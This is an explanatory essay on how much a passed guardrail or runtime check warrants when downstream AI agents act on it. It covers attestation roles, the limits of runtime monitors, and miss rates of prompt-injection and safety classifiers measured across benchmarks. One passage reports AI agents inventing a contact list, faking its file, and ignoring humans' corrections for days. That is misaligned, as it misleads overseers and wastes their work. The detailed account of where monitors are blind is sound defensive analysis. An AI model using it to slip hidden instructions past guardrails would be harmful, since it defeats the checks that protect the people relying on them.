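# What a passed runtime check warrants when other systems rely on it

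## How a check's verdict becomes a credential

A runtime check is a test that software applies to an input, an output or an action while a system is running. Examples include spam filters, filters that screen what people type into a chatbot, and tests that can stop an AI agent (a language model that plans steps and carries them out with software tools) before it deletes a file. Most of these checks return a short verdict. When a check finds nothing to block, the verdict is a pass, and the item moves on to the next component, which usually acts on the pass without rechecking the item. The question of how much to infer from a pass came up in email, web security and hardware long before anyone chained AI agents together.

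A company might use AI agents to pay its suppliers. A guardrail scans each supplier email for hidden instructions, meaning text intended to steer an AI system rather than inform a reader. If it finds none, it marks the email "passed". A planning agent reads the mark, takes the amount and account number from the invoice, and drafts a payment. A payment agent then executes the payment, and neither agent scans the email again.

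Vendors sell something close to each of these steps. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview feature of its Defender security product that isolates emails carrying malicious AI instructions before delivery. The feature is on by default for customers of Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 and quarantines flagged mail as high-confidence phishing, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The only sign that an email passed is that it arrived. At a later step, the finance-software company Ramp added agents in October 2025 that automate invoice coding, approval and payment processing, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*. By contrast, Microsoft's Payables Agent drafts purchase invoices from emailed vendor invoices, but a person must review and approve each draft before posting.

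### Checks, verdicts and credentials

A runtime check differs from a monitor, which watches a running system and reports any violation of a stated property. The difference affects how much time a pass covers. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender's protection for AI agents scans when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs, and after the tool responds. Each scan is an inline check, and Defender does not continuously monitor the agent between scans.

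A guardrail is a check around an AI model or agent that can block what it classifies as unsafe. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that guardrails may run before, during or after the agent acts. Many contain a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, typically by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Llama Guard, one of the survey's examples, classifies a language model's input and output text as safe or unsafe. The guardrail passes on the category as its verdict, usually without the score or anything else the classifier computed from the text.

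An attestation is a signed statement that a named party observed or verified something. The "passed" mark on the supplier's email has no signature, so it is a verdict, not an attestation.

A verdict becomes a credential when someone acts on it without having seen the evidence behind it. The payment agent clearly does this, because it never receives the email. The planning agent does so in part, because it reads the email for an amount and an account number but doesn't see what the guardrail examined or how close the score came to the threshold. The guardrail's "passed" reports the result of one scan, but two steps later the payment agent treats it as permission to move money, although no one has added any evidence.

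Agents can treat something as a credential even when no check has been done. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file took its existence as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the list while humans repeatedly told them there wasn't one. This is a single anecdote about models now well behind the frontier, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show the mechanism, which is that the agents relied on the file's existence without considering what it was evidence of.

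### Attester, verifier and relying party

People working on remote attestation, a family of techniques that let one computer give evidence of its state to another that cannot inspect it, have worked out this division of labour most carefully. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's protocols, published it as RFC 9334.

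The attester produces evidence about itself, such as measurements of a laptop's firmware and operating system. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether a bank's server should transact with the laptop.

Turning a check's verdict into a credential takes two appraisals. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy set by its owner, often using known-good values from a manufacturer. The relying party then compares the attestation result with a policy set by its own administrator. Birkholz and colleagues give an example of why passing the first appraisal may not be enough to pass the second: a company that checks devices at the edge of its network may want to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of a given make. Similarly, the supplier's email may be free of hidden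 instructions and still come from a firm the company owes nothing.

In the email example, the guardrail performs the first appraisal, and the second is a single rule that drafts the payment if the mark reads "passed". The architecture permits this, since an attestation result may be a bare yes or no, and the simplest policy grants full access on a yes. The result may also carry more detailed claims for the relying party to weigh, but the relying party can weigh only what the result contains.

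Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that other system that can inform the choice. A pass is, at best, information about the trustworthiness of the email. Drafting the payment is an act of trust, but the guardrail did not decide to trust the email. Arguably a developer, not the planning agent, made that decision once for all future emails by writing the rule that "passed" triggers a draft.

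In this architecture, the relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until an authentic result arrives and satisfies the relying party's policy. A missing verdict therefore counts as a failure. If the guardrail goes down and emails arrive unmarked, payments stop. A planning agent built to proceed unless it sees "failed" would instead treat every outage as a pass. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* likewise recommends that an action not go ahead if its review times out or becomes unavailable.

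### Passports and background checks

The attestation result can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets the result back, and presents it to the relying party, and perhaps later to others, much as a traveler shows a birth certificate to get a passport and then shows only the passport at immigration. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier without processing it and receives the result directly, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In both models, the verifier appraises the evidence and the relying party applies its own policy to the result.

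The email example fits these roles imperfectly. An attester in RFC 9334 is typically a device with a protected component that measures the rest of the device, whereas an email is only inspected. The other roles fit if we treat the email as the attester and its content as the evidence.

| | Passport model | Background-check model |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The supplier's email | The supplier's email |
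| Verifier | The guardrail, at the mailbox | The guardrail, on request |
| Who sends the evidence to the verifier | The mail system, on arrival | The planning agent, before it drafts |
| How the result travels | As a mark on the email | Directly from guardrail to planning agent |
| Relying party | The planning agent, and any later reader of the mark | The planning agent that asked |

As described, the example follows the passport model, and ordinary email has worked this way for years. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies a header called Authentication-Results, in which the receiving organisation's mail server records the outcome of its checks on a message's origin. Mail programs and filters downstream read the header instead of repeating the checks. The header's presence does not make its contents valid, so software that reads it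 needs some basis for trusting the server that wrote it and the path in between. The organisation also has to strip incoming headers that claim to be its own. The default is again disbelief, in that mail programs should ignore the header when making filtering decisions until a user or administrator enables it, and any list of trusted servers should start out empty.

With a background check, the planning agent would submit the email to the guardrail just before drafting the payment. This requires an extra call for every decision, and the decision has to wait if the guardrail is unavailable. But the verdict is more recent, and no mark has to stay attached to the email on its way to the planning agent. The planning agent could also, in principle, request a check suited to a payment instead of relying on one designed for a mailbox.

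The payment agent fits neither model because it receives a draft without the email or the mark, so it relies on the guardrail only indirectly, through the planning agent. Common agent designs easily produce this arrangement. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Developers who want a check around every tool call have to attach it to the tools. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a network of organisations that likewise checks an agent's build once, when a request enters, and does not check the agents that the request reaches later.

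### Why components delegate checks

Components can still reasonably rely on each other's checks. If every component repeated every check, most systems would be slower and more expensive, and some would be less safe.

The plainest reason to reuse a check's verdict is to avoid repeating work. Kucherawy says one of the header's main purposes is to relieve mail programs of authentication work. Birkholz and colleagues note that on small devices, computing evidence or a result can use a substantial part of the energy budget, which makes caching and reuse especially valuable. In agent systems, the check often costs less than the work that follows it. OpenAI suggests running a fast input guardrail before the expensive or consequential part of a workflow begins, but this saves money only if the later parts rely on the guardrail's result.

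The verifier may also have expertise that the relying party lacks. Evidence from devices tends to be specific to a vendor, and a verifier can translate it into a result that any relying party can read. The relying party then needs a trust relationship with one verifier instead of with every manufacturer. A payment agent is even less equipped to judge whether invisible text in an email is an attack or a formatting accident. A security vendor can maintain a classifier for that and update it in one place, but a mistake in the classifier then reaches everyone who relies on it.

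Evidence can also expose a device's internal state and its users' personal data, and the appraisal policy could help an attacker, so Birkholz and colleagues advise that attesters send sensitive evidence only to verifiers they trust. In the email case, the payment agent can do its job without access to the company's correspondence. An agent that never reads the email also cannot follow instructions hidden in it, and that protection would be lost if the payment agent scanned everything again.

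Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, write that a relying party may delegate verification to another party while retaining the decision. But there are limits to what it can delegate. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) applies the end-to-end argument to agents. According to this principle of system design, guaranteeing a property takes knowledge that only the endpoints have. On this view, checks along the way are worth adding for containment and performance, but they can't replace a check at the end. The guardrail at the mailbox can't tell whether the payment is right because that depends on the purchase order, which it has no access to.

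### What a bare "passed" leaves open

A "passed" verdict doesn't include what the guardrail examined, which rule it applied, or how reliable the check was. The planning agent would need this information to keep more than nominal control of the decision.

A check often examines less than its position in the system suggests. Microsoft Defender scans email attachments, but it cannot fully analyse a password-protected one if it cannot obtain the password. Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026) describes a setting, announced in July 2026, that quarantines such emails. The setting is off unless an administrator turns it on. Without it, an email that Defender could not fully analyse may reach the same inbox as one it scanned in full, and suppliers do send invoices as password-protected files. The Authentication-Results header handles this better because it lists results by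 method and has a separate value, "none", to keep an absent result from looking like a pass.

The rule a check applies matters as much as its scope. A guardrail that looks for hidden instructions does not check whether the account number belongs to the supplier, so it correctly passes an email with no hidden text and a wrong account number. Kucherawy warns of the same gap in email authentication, where a "pass" does not make a message trustworthy because spam can carry a valid signature from the spammer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes a way to prove cryptographically that an agent ran a particular guardrail, and cautions against advertising this as proof of safety. Li and Xia distinguish four properties of a record: whether it really comes from its stated issuer, whether anyone has altered it, whether it satisfies a named policy, and whether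 it suffices for the decision at hand. The mark on the supplier's email could have the first three properties and still not be enough to justify sending money.

Checks that return the same verdict can differ greatly in reliability. The check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* compares a cryptographic hash of an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) with the hash of the approved version, and for practical purposes any change to the prompt produces a mismatch. A classifier that looks for hidden instructions can only estimate whether they are present, and it misses some of them. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that attestation results differ in strength, depending on how well the verifier can evaluate the attester. A yes-or-no result omits that difference, so the planning agent cannot recover it from the mark.

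## What a monitor can conclude from what it observes

A verdict can't establish more than the check's evidence supports, however detailed the verdict is. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that builds monitors from precisely stated requirements, has exact results on how much a monitor can conclude from what it observes. These results apply to any check that runs alongside a system, including the guardrail on the supplier's email.

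### Traces, properties and monitors

A trace is the sequence of events that a system produces as it runs. In the payment system, a trace might begin with an email arriving, the planning agent drafting a payment, the payment agent paying account 4471, and the bookkeeping software reconciling that payment with the bank statement. A property is the set of traces that meet some requirement. For example, "Never pay an account that is not on the approved list" is the set of all traces without such a payment. A monitor reads a trace event by event and reports whether the trace belongs to the set.

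The theory usually treats traces as infinite, since a system such as a payment system has no planned end. A monitor observes only a prefix, the finite part of the trace so far. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) contrasts monitoring with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system before it runs and needs a precise model to do so. A monitor needs no model, so it also works on black boxes, which is most of its appeal for AI agents. However, its verdict covers only the part of one run that it has observed so far.

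Bauer and colleagues write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Given a finite prefix and a property, their monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- true, if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the property;
- false, if no infinite continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

"Every continuation" includes continuations that this particular system would never produce, because the monitor has no model with which to exclude them.

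A company might require that no payment goes to a supplier until a clerk has confirmed the account. Before either event, the monitor's verdict is inconclusive. The verdict becomes permanently false if a payment comes first and permanently true if the confirmation comes first, in which case the operator can switch the monitor off. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to choose true or false before either event had settled the question. Most deployed checks have only two verdicts, block and pass, so "passed" can mean either that the requirement now holds permanently or that nothing has broken it yet.

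Better engineering would not remove the inconclusive verdict, because a monitor can already return true or false at the earliest event the definition allows. Bauer and colleagues prove this for a finite-state monitor that they show how to build automatically from any LTL formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) has since given the three-valued logic a direct definition, with every proof checked by computer. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the approach to a logic for concurrent systems.

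### Three requirements on the payment system

A monitor that checks the rule "never pay an account off the approved list" returns a verdict of false after one payment to an unlisted account. It can never return true, because the next payment could always go to an unlisted account, so the verdict is still inconclusive after ten years and a million correct payments. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, meaning that every trace that violates it does so at a definite event, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. If the monitor has reported no violation, received every payment and had the right list, then no violation has occurred so far.

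A monitor can never reach a verdict on the requirement that every payment is eventually reconciled. After any prefix of the trace, the bookkeeping software might reconcile everything outstanding and keep doing so forever, or the company might make one more payment that nobody ever reconciles. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) makes the same point about the requirement that every request is finally acknowledged. Requirements that something good eventually happens are called liveness properties. They are a little easier to monitor one item at a time, because a monitor can confirm that payment 17 is eventually reconciled on the day it happens, although it can never rule this out beforehand.

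Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if, after every prefix, some further events could still produce a verdict of true or false. Many requirements that engineers write fail this test. In the journal version of *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors could never leave the inconclusive state.

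"Monitorable" also has competing definitions. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which is monitorable under the definition Bauer and colleagues use but not under several others. A monitor for this requirement can report a failure, but it never returns a verdict if a run continues without failing or succeeding. A vendor's claim that a requirement is monitorable therefore doesn't establish which verdicts the monitor can return.

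Reconciliation has two common repairs. Bauer and colleagues split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict is presumably false while a payment is outstanding and presumably true once the backlog is clear. This is useful, but it describes the backlog and doesn't predict anything. The other repair is to add a deadline. "Every payment is reconciled within five working days" is a safety property, because a late payment violates it at a definite moment. The deadline also changes the requirement, since a payment reconciled on day six now violates it.

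A monitor cannot establish from a single trace that secret data does not influence outputs. Suppose the planning agent can read the company's bank balance, and the balance must not affect what it writes to suppliers. A trace shows a balance of €40,000 and an email promising payment on the 30th. The trace doesn't show whether the email would have been different with a balance of €4 million, because that depends on what the system does in other runs.

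*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives requirements like this their name. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's possible traces is one of those sets. An ordinary property accepts or rejects each run on its own, but a hyperproperty can make one run acceptable only if some other run is also possible. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty.

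Recording many runs is of limited help. Observational determinism, one version of the secrecy requirement, requires that any two runs that start out the same for a public observer continue to look the same. Two recorded runs are enough to refute it. But a language model that samples its words at random will phrase the same reply differently on different days, even when the balance is unchanged, so an agent that leaks nothing would fail. Another version, generalised noninterference, allows for randomness by requiring only that for any two runs there is a possible third run with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite set of recordings can refute this, because the system may be able to produce the third run even if it hasn't yet.

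Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, show that black-box monitoring is in general infeasible for a standard logic of hyperproperties. They propose combining the monitor with analysis of the system itself while it runs, which is hard to do for a component built on a large neural network.

Blocking some of a system's runs can also break a hyperproperty such as secrecy, though it never breaks an ordinary property, since the remaining runs still satisfy it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the system is restricted to the runs in which it outputs the secret bit, every output reveals the secret. Similarly, if a guardrail blocked "we will pay today" emails whenever a company's balance was low, suppliers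 could infer the low balance from not receiving one.

### The observation limit

All of these difficulties follow from one argument. A monitor's observation of a run is everything it receives during that run, including the answers from any database it consults. The monitor computes its verdict from this observation alone, so if a safe run and an unsafe run produce the same observation, it returns the same verdict for both. It then either passes both and misses the unsafe run, or blocks both and raises a false alarm on the safe one.

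If a safe run and an unsafe run produce the same observation, a monitor can't tell them apart by randomizing its decision. It still passes both with the same probability p, so it misses the unsafe run with probability p and blocks the safe run with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities always add up to 1. A more capable model or more computing time doesn't help either, because the monitor can only distinguish the runs if it observes something that differs between them.

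For example, an invoice with a new account number arrives from a supplier's email address. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone else may have taken over the mailbox. If the email would be identical in both cases, a guardrail that receives only the email cannot tell them apart, however good it is. A phone call to the supplier on a known number could reveal which case it is.

The earlier cases fit the same pattern. The verdict on the approved list is inconclusive when the prefix the monitor has read could begin either a trace that stays clean or one that later goes wrong. In the secrecy case, a system that leaks and a system that doesn't can produce the same recorded run.

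*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes a monitor that works from only the visible part of the trace and has additional verdicts to reflect that limit. One of these verdicts means that the answer is unknown but that the monitor will never be able to report a violation.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes a full record of an agent's run from a narrower record of which evidence supports which claim, and notes that different runs can have the same narrower record. A monitor that reads only the narrower record can't tell those runs apart. For example, it might confirm that an invoice supports the amount in a draft payment but miss that something else in the run led the agent to draft the payment.

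### Which requirements a guardrail can enforce

A guardrail has to stop a bad action as well as detect it, which further narrows the range of requirements it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed mechanisms that watch a system's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy, such as firewalls and most operating system protections. Such a mechanism has no access to future steps or other possible runs, so the policies it can enforce must meet three constraints. The policy must judge each run on its own, which excludes restrictions on information flow. If the policy forbids a partial run, it must also forbid every continuation of that run, because the system might stop before a later step makes the run acceptable. Finally, every forbidden run must be recognisable as forbidden after finitely many steps.

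Together these conditions define safety properties, so a mechanism of this kind can enforce only those. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Nobody waits more than N seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, generalise this by distinguishing actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. In the payment system, a guardrail can prevent a transfer but can only observe that a fifth working day has passed, so the reconciliation deadline allows it to detect lateness but not prevent it.

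For secrecy, Schneider notes that mechanisms of this kind work by enforcing a stricter policy that implies the one people want. For example, a company could bar any agent that has read the bank balance from emailing suppliers afterwards. This rule is an enforceable safety property, but it would also block many harmless emails. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the rule works only if its definition of "emailing" includes them all.

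### Written rules and learned classifiers

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written the property down. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such properties for AI agents. Each rule names a triggering event, a set of conditions to check, and a response. In the paper's introductory example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule is violated when its event occurs and all its conditions are true. Other responses include stopping the agent or having a language model re-examine the planned action.

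Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on an agent that carries out household tasks, some of them hazardous. With the rules, the agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, and its completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result is good evidence that the rules block the hazards they describe but only weak evidence that they would block others.

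A written rule can still diverge from its purpose, because its conditions are small programs. In the transfer example, the user wants to send $100 to their son Bob but may also have a colleague called Bob. If the family-member condition compares only names, the observation limit applies, and transfers to either Bob get the same verdict. A rule can also flag harmless behavior. In a test with a coding agent, the rules flagged 24 programs for a risky way of loading data, and the researchers inspected them and judged all 24 harmless.

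Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules. Of the cases that o1's rules for the household agent flagged, 95.56% were risky, but the rules caught only 70.96% of all risky cases. Today's models would probably write better rules, but a rule can run exactly as written and still miss a risk that its wording leaves out.

A learned classifier has no wording to inspect. It learns to score texts from examples that people have labelled as hidden instructions or ordinary text, and what it actually checks is whether a text scores below the threshold. A definite set of texts meets that condition, but nobody can find the set's boundary by inspecting the model, and the company can compare the set with what it wanted only by trying examples. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues,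 2023) quotes the slogan "data is the new specification" for this situation.

A classifier's error is the total probability of the inputs it labels wrongly. It depends on the correct label for each possible input and on the operational profile, which is the probability that each input turns up in use. Both are outside the classifier, so if a company starts dealing with suppliers who write in a different style, the error can change even though the classifier hasn't. Where careful people would label the same text differently, no classifier can bring the error to zero.

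An auditor with complete records can determine afterwards whether a payment went to an unlisted account, but has to decide what counts as a hidden instruction before determining whether an email contained one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, found that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running. Teams therefore track shifts in the inputs and predictions as a proxy for accuracy.

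It can still be reasonable to use a classifier. Bensalem and colleagues observe that people turn to machine learning when they can't program the function they need, and spotting hidden instructions looks like such a case. A list of forbidden phrases would be easy to read but would probably work less well. It seems right to use a written rule wherever the requirement allows one, as it does for the approved list. If a rule's condition calls a classifier, however, the rule's pass is only as definite as the classifier's.

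A relying party can write out exactly what each kind of pass entitles it to assert. For checks that run at 14:05 on a given day:

| Check | Sentence that a pass licenses |
|---|---|
| Approved list | "In the events that the monitor received up to 14:05, no payment went to an account off the list it was using." |
| Confirmation before first payment | "In the events that the monitor received, the clerk's confirmation came before the first payment, and no later event can change that." |
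| Eventual reconciliation, no deadline | None about the future. At most: "The monitor's records show no outstanding payment at 14:05." |
| Reconciliation within five working days | "In the events that the monitor received up to 14:05, no payment had gone unreconciled for more than five working days." |
| Secret balance, by comparing runs | "Among the recorded runs, no two with the same public inputs produced different outputs." |
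| Learned classifier | "This version of the classifier gave the text it received a score below the threshold." |

The classifier's sentence doesn't mention hidden instructions, so inferring anything about them from the score requires evidence of how often this classifier is wrong on email like the company's.

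## How much a pass lowers the chance that something is wrong

A relying party needs three numbers to calculate the probability that an item is bad even though it passed a classifier's check. The miss rate, m, is the share of bad items that the check lets through. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of good items that it blocks. The base rate, b, is the share of bad items among everything that reaches the check. A vendor can estimate m and f by testing its product, but b depends on who sends items to the relying party.

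### From error rates to a probability

Suppose N items reach the check. Then bN of them are bad, and the check passes bmN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N are good, and the check passes (1 − b)(1 − f)N of those. The share of bad items among everything that passed is therefore

P(bad | pass) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, applied to a pass.

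Suppose the guardrail on supplier emails misses 10% of the emails that contain hidden instructions and blocks 1% of the clean ones. The company receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are bad. The guardrail passes 10 bad emails and 98,901 clean ones, so 10 of the 98,911 passed emails are bad. A pass therefore lowers the chance that an email is bad from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900.

Now suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 emails are bad. The same guardrail passes 500 bad emails and 94,050 clean ones, so about 1 in 190 passed emails is bad. A passed email is now about 50 times as likely to be bad, but it carries the same mark, so a planning agent that reads only the mark can't tell the two situations apart.

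The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of bad items for each good one:

odds after a pass = odds before × m / (1 − f).

The factor m / (1 − f) is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which is the rate at which bad items pass divided by the rate at which good items pass. In the email example it is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.101, so a pass cuts the odds that an item is bad roughly tenfold at any base rate. The ratio is 0 if no bad item ever passes, and 1 if bad and good items pass equally often, in which case a pass is no evidence.

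The false alarm rate f has little effect on this ratio. Raising f from 1% to 10% only raises the ratio from 0.101 to 0.111, whereas doubling the miss rate m doubles it. False alarms still matter to the company, because each one is a real invoice that didn't arrive, but a relying party that wants to know how much a pass lowers the chance that something is wrong should ask about the miss rate.

Two figures that vendors often quote can mislead here. The first is the share of passed items that are clean. It is 99.99% in the first example, but 99.9% of the emails were clean before the check. The second is accuracy, the share of all items that a check classifies correctly. The guardrail in the first example classifies about 98.99% of emails correctly. A guardrail that passed every email would classify about 99.9% correctly, even though a pass from it would not lower the chance that an email is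 bad.

### Measured guardrails

*Proof-of-Guardrail*, the proposal for proving cryptographically that a guardrail ran, includes a small table of how well the guardrails performed. For Llama Guard 3, tested on examples from ToxicChat, a public dataset of conversations between users and a chatbot, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives these figures:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
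|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Recall is the share of items in a category that the guardrail labelled correctly. The guardrail caught 54% of the unsafe items, so m is 46%, and passed 89% of the safe ones, so f is 11%. Precision is the share of items with a given label that were labelled correctly. Of the items labelled safe, 87% were safe, so 13% of the passes were wrong.

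The table omits the base rate, but only a rate near 22% fits these numbers. A pass from Llama Guard 3 therefore lowered the chance that an item was unsafe from about 22% to 13%. The likelihood ratio is 0.46 / 0.89, or about 0.52, so a pass roughly halved the odds that an item was unsafe.

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and some newer guardrails do better. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guardrail models on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. PolyGuard-8B, a 2025 model, had the best balance on prompts, with a miss rate of 9.58% and a false alarm rate of 9.11%. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.105, close to that of the imaginary email guardrail. PolyGuard-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.17% on prompts, compared with 73.14% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and only 66.52% for its successor, Llama Guard 4.

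Here is what a pass from each would leave at different base rates, if the error rates stayed the same:

| Chance that an item is bad before the check | After a pass from Llama Guard 3 | After a pass from PolyGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 22% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 34% | 10% |

The two models' columns can't be compared fairly because the error rates come from different test sets, and the labels differ too. Wu and colleagues had three language models label each item and took the majority vote. People stepped in when no model in the majority could quote supporting text. A "miss" in that study is a disagreement with those labels.

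### Why a miss rate belongs to its test set

A miss rate is an average over whichever bad items the testers collected. Suppose a guardrail misses 2% of one kind of hidden instruction and 60% of another. On a test set with nine of the first kind for every one of the second, its miss rate is 7.8%. If a company receives the two kinds equally often, the same guardrail misses 31% of them.

Real differences can be much larger. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors that look for instructions hidden in the text that software tools return to agents. To get outputs known to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted instructions in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as bad if it differed from the clean version. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied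 emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of the harmless items. The detector PIGuard then caught 95.1% of the planted instructions in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 0.05 on BIPIA and 0.99 on AgentDojo. If 1 item in 1,000 is bad before the check, about 1 in 20,000 of the items that pass is bad at the BIPIA rate. At the AgentDojo rate it is about 1 in 1,010, so the company learns almost nothing from the pass. PIGuard's default threshold catches more, but it also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks.

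Liu traces the gap to training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, so its BIPIA score partly measured how well it recognised text it had already seen. Horizon-Labs' detector, the best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text shaped like agent inputs. As far as Liu could find, its training data did not overlap with any of the three benchmarks. It caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA.

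Rankings by detection rate on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that is 1 when they match and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks, it was only 0.28 for detection rate but 0.67 for false alarm rate. This is a problem for relying parties because the value of a pass depends mostly on the miss rate.

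Guardrails that screen prompts for harmful content show a similar pattern. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained three versions of one guardrail, each on a different dataset (ToxicChat, AEGIS2.0 or WildGuardMix), and tested each version on all three. The version trained on ToxicChat missed 9.67% of unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, 26.06% in AEGIS2.0 and 36.34% in WildGuardMix. False alarm rates can also vary by dataset. The version trained on WildGuardMix blocked 6.18% of safe prompts in WildGuardMix and 38.45% in AEGIS2.0.

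Liu recommends checking what a detector was trained on, then testing it on the agent's own tool outputs at a low false alarm rate. That seems right, but a company that tries it will soon run short of bad outputs to test on.

### Small samples and zero misses

Only bad items provide evidence about the miss rate. If 30 of the 10,000 emails in a test are bad, the sample size for estimating the miss rate is 30.

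*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a guardrail that missed 6 of 369 violations, or 1.63%, on examples held out from training. The paper gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, for the guardrail's overall accuracy. The same method applied to the misses gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.5%. The upper end is nearly five times the lower end, so the odds that something is wrong after a pass vary by the same factor. The interval covers only random variation in sampling from this one source of examples, and doesn't account for a company whose traffic is different.

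A check's miss rate can be above zero even when a test finds no misses. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial turns up no cases of a feared side effect. They usually use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n when none of n patients has the side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975.

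If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n independent bad items is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n, which is the rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

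If a check catches all 30 bad emails in a test, its miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, a company needs to test the check on 3,000 bad emails with no misses. If 1 email in 1,000 is bad, finding that many takes about three million emails, so most companies would have to write or buy their test cases. The error rates would then be measured on those test cases instead of the company's real email, with all the problems that Liu found.

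The items also have to be independent. The Horizon-Labs detector caught all 584 bad outputs that Liu made from τ-bench, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at 3/584, or about 0.5%. But Liu built those outputs from only 62 different planted instructions. If outputs that share an instruction tend to be caught or missed together, the effective sample is closer to 62 and the limit closer to 5%. On BIPIA, at the same false alarm rate, the detector missed 62.3%, so even the looser limit holds only for instructions and tool outputs like those in the τ-bench test.

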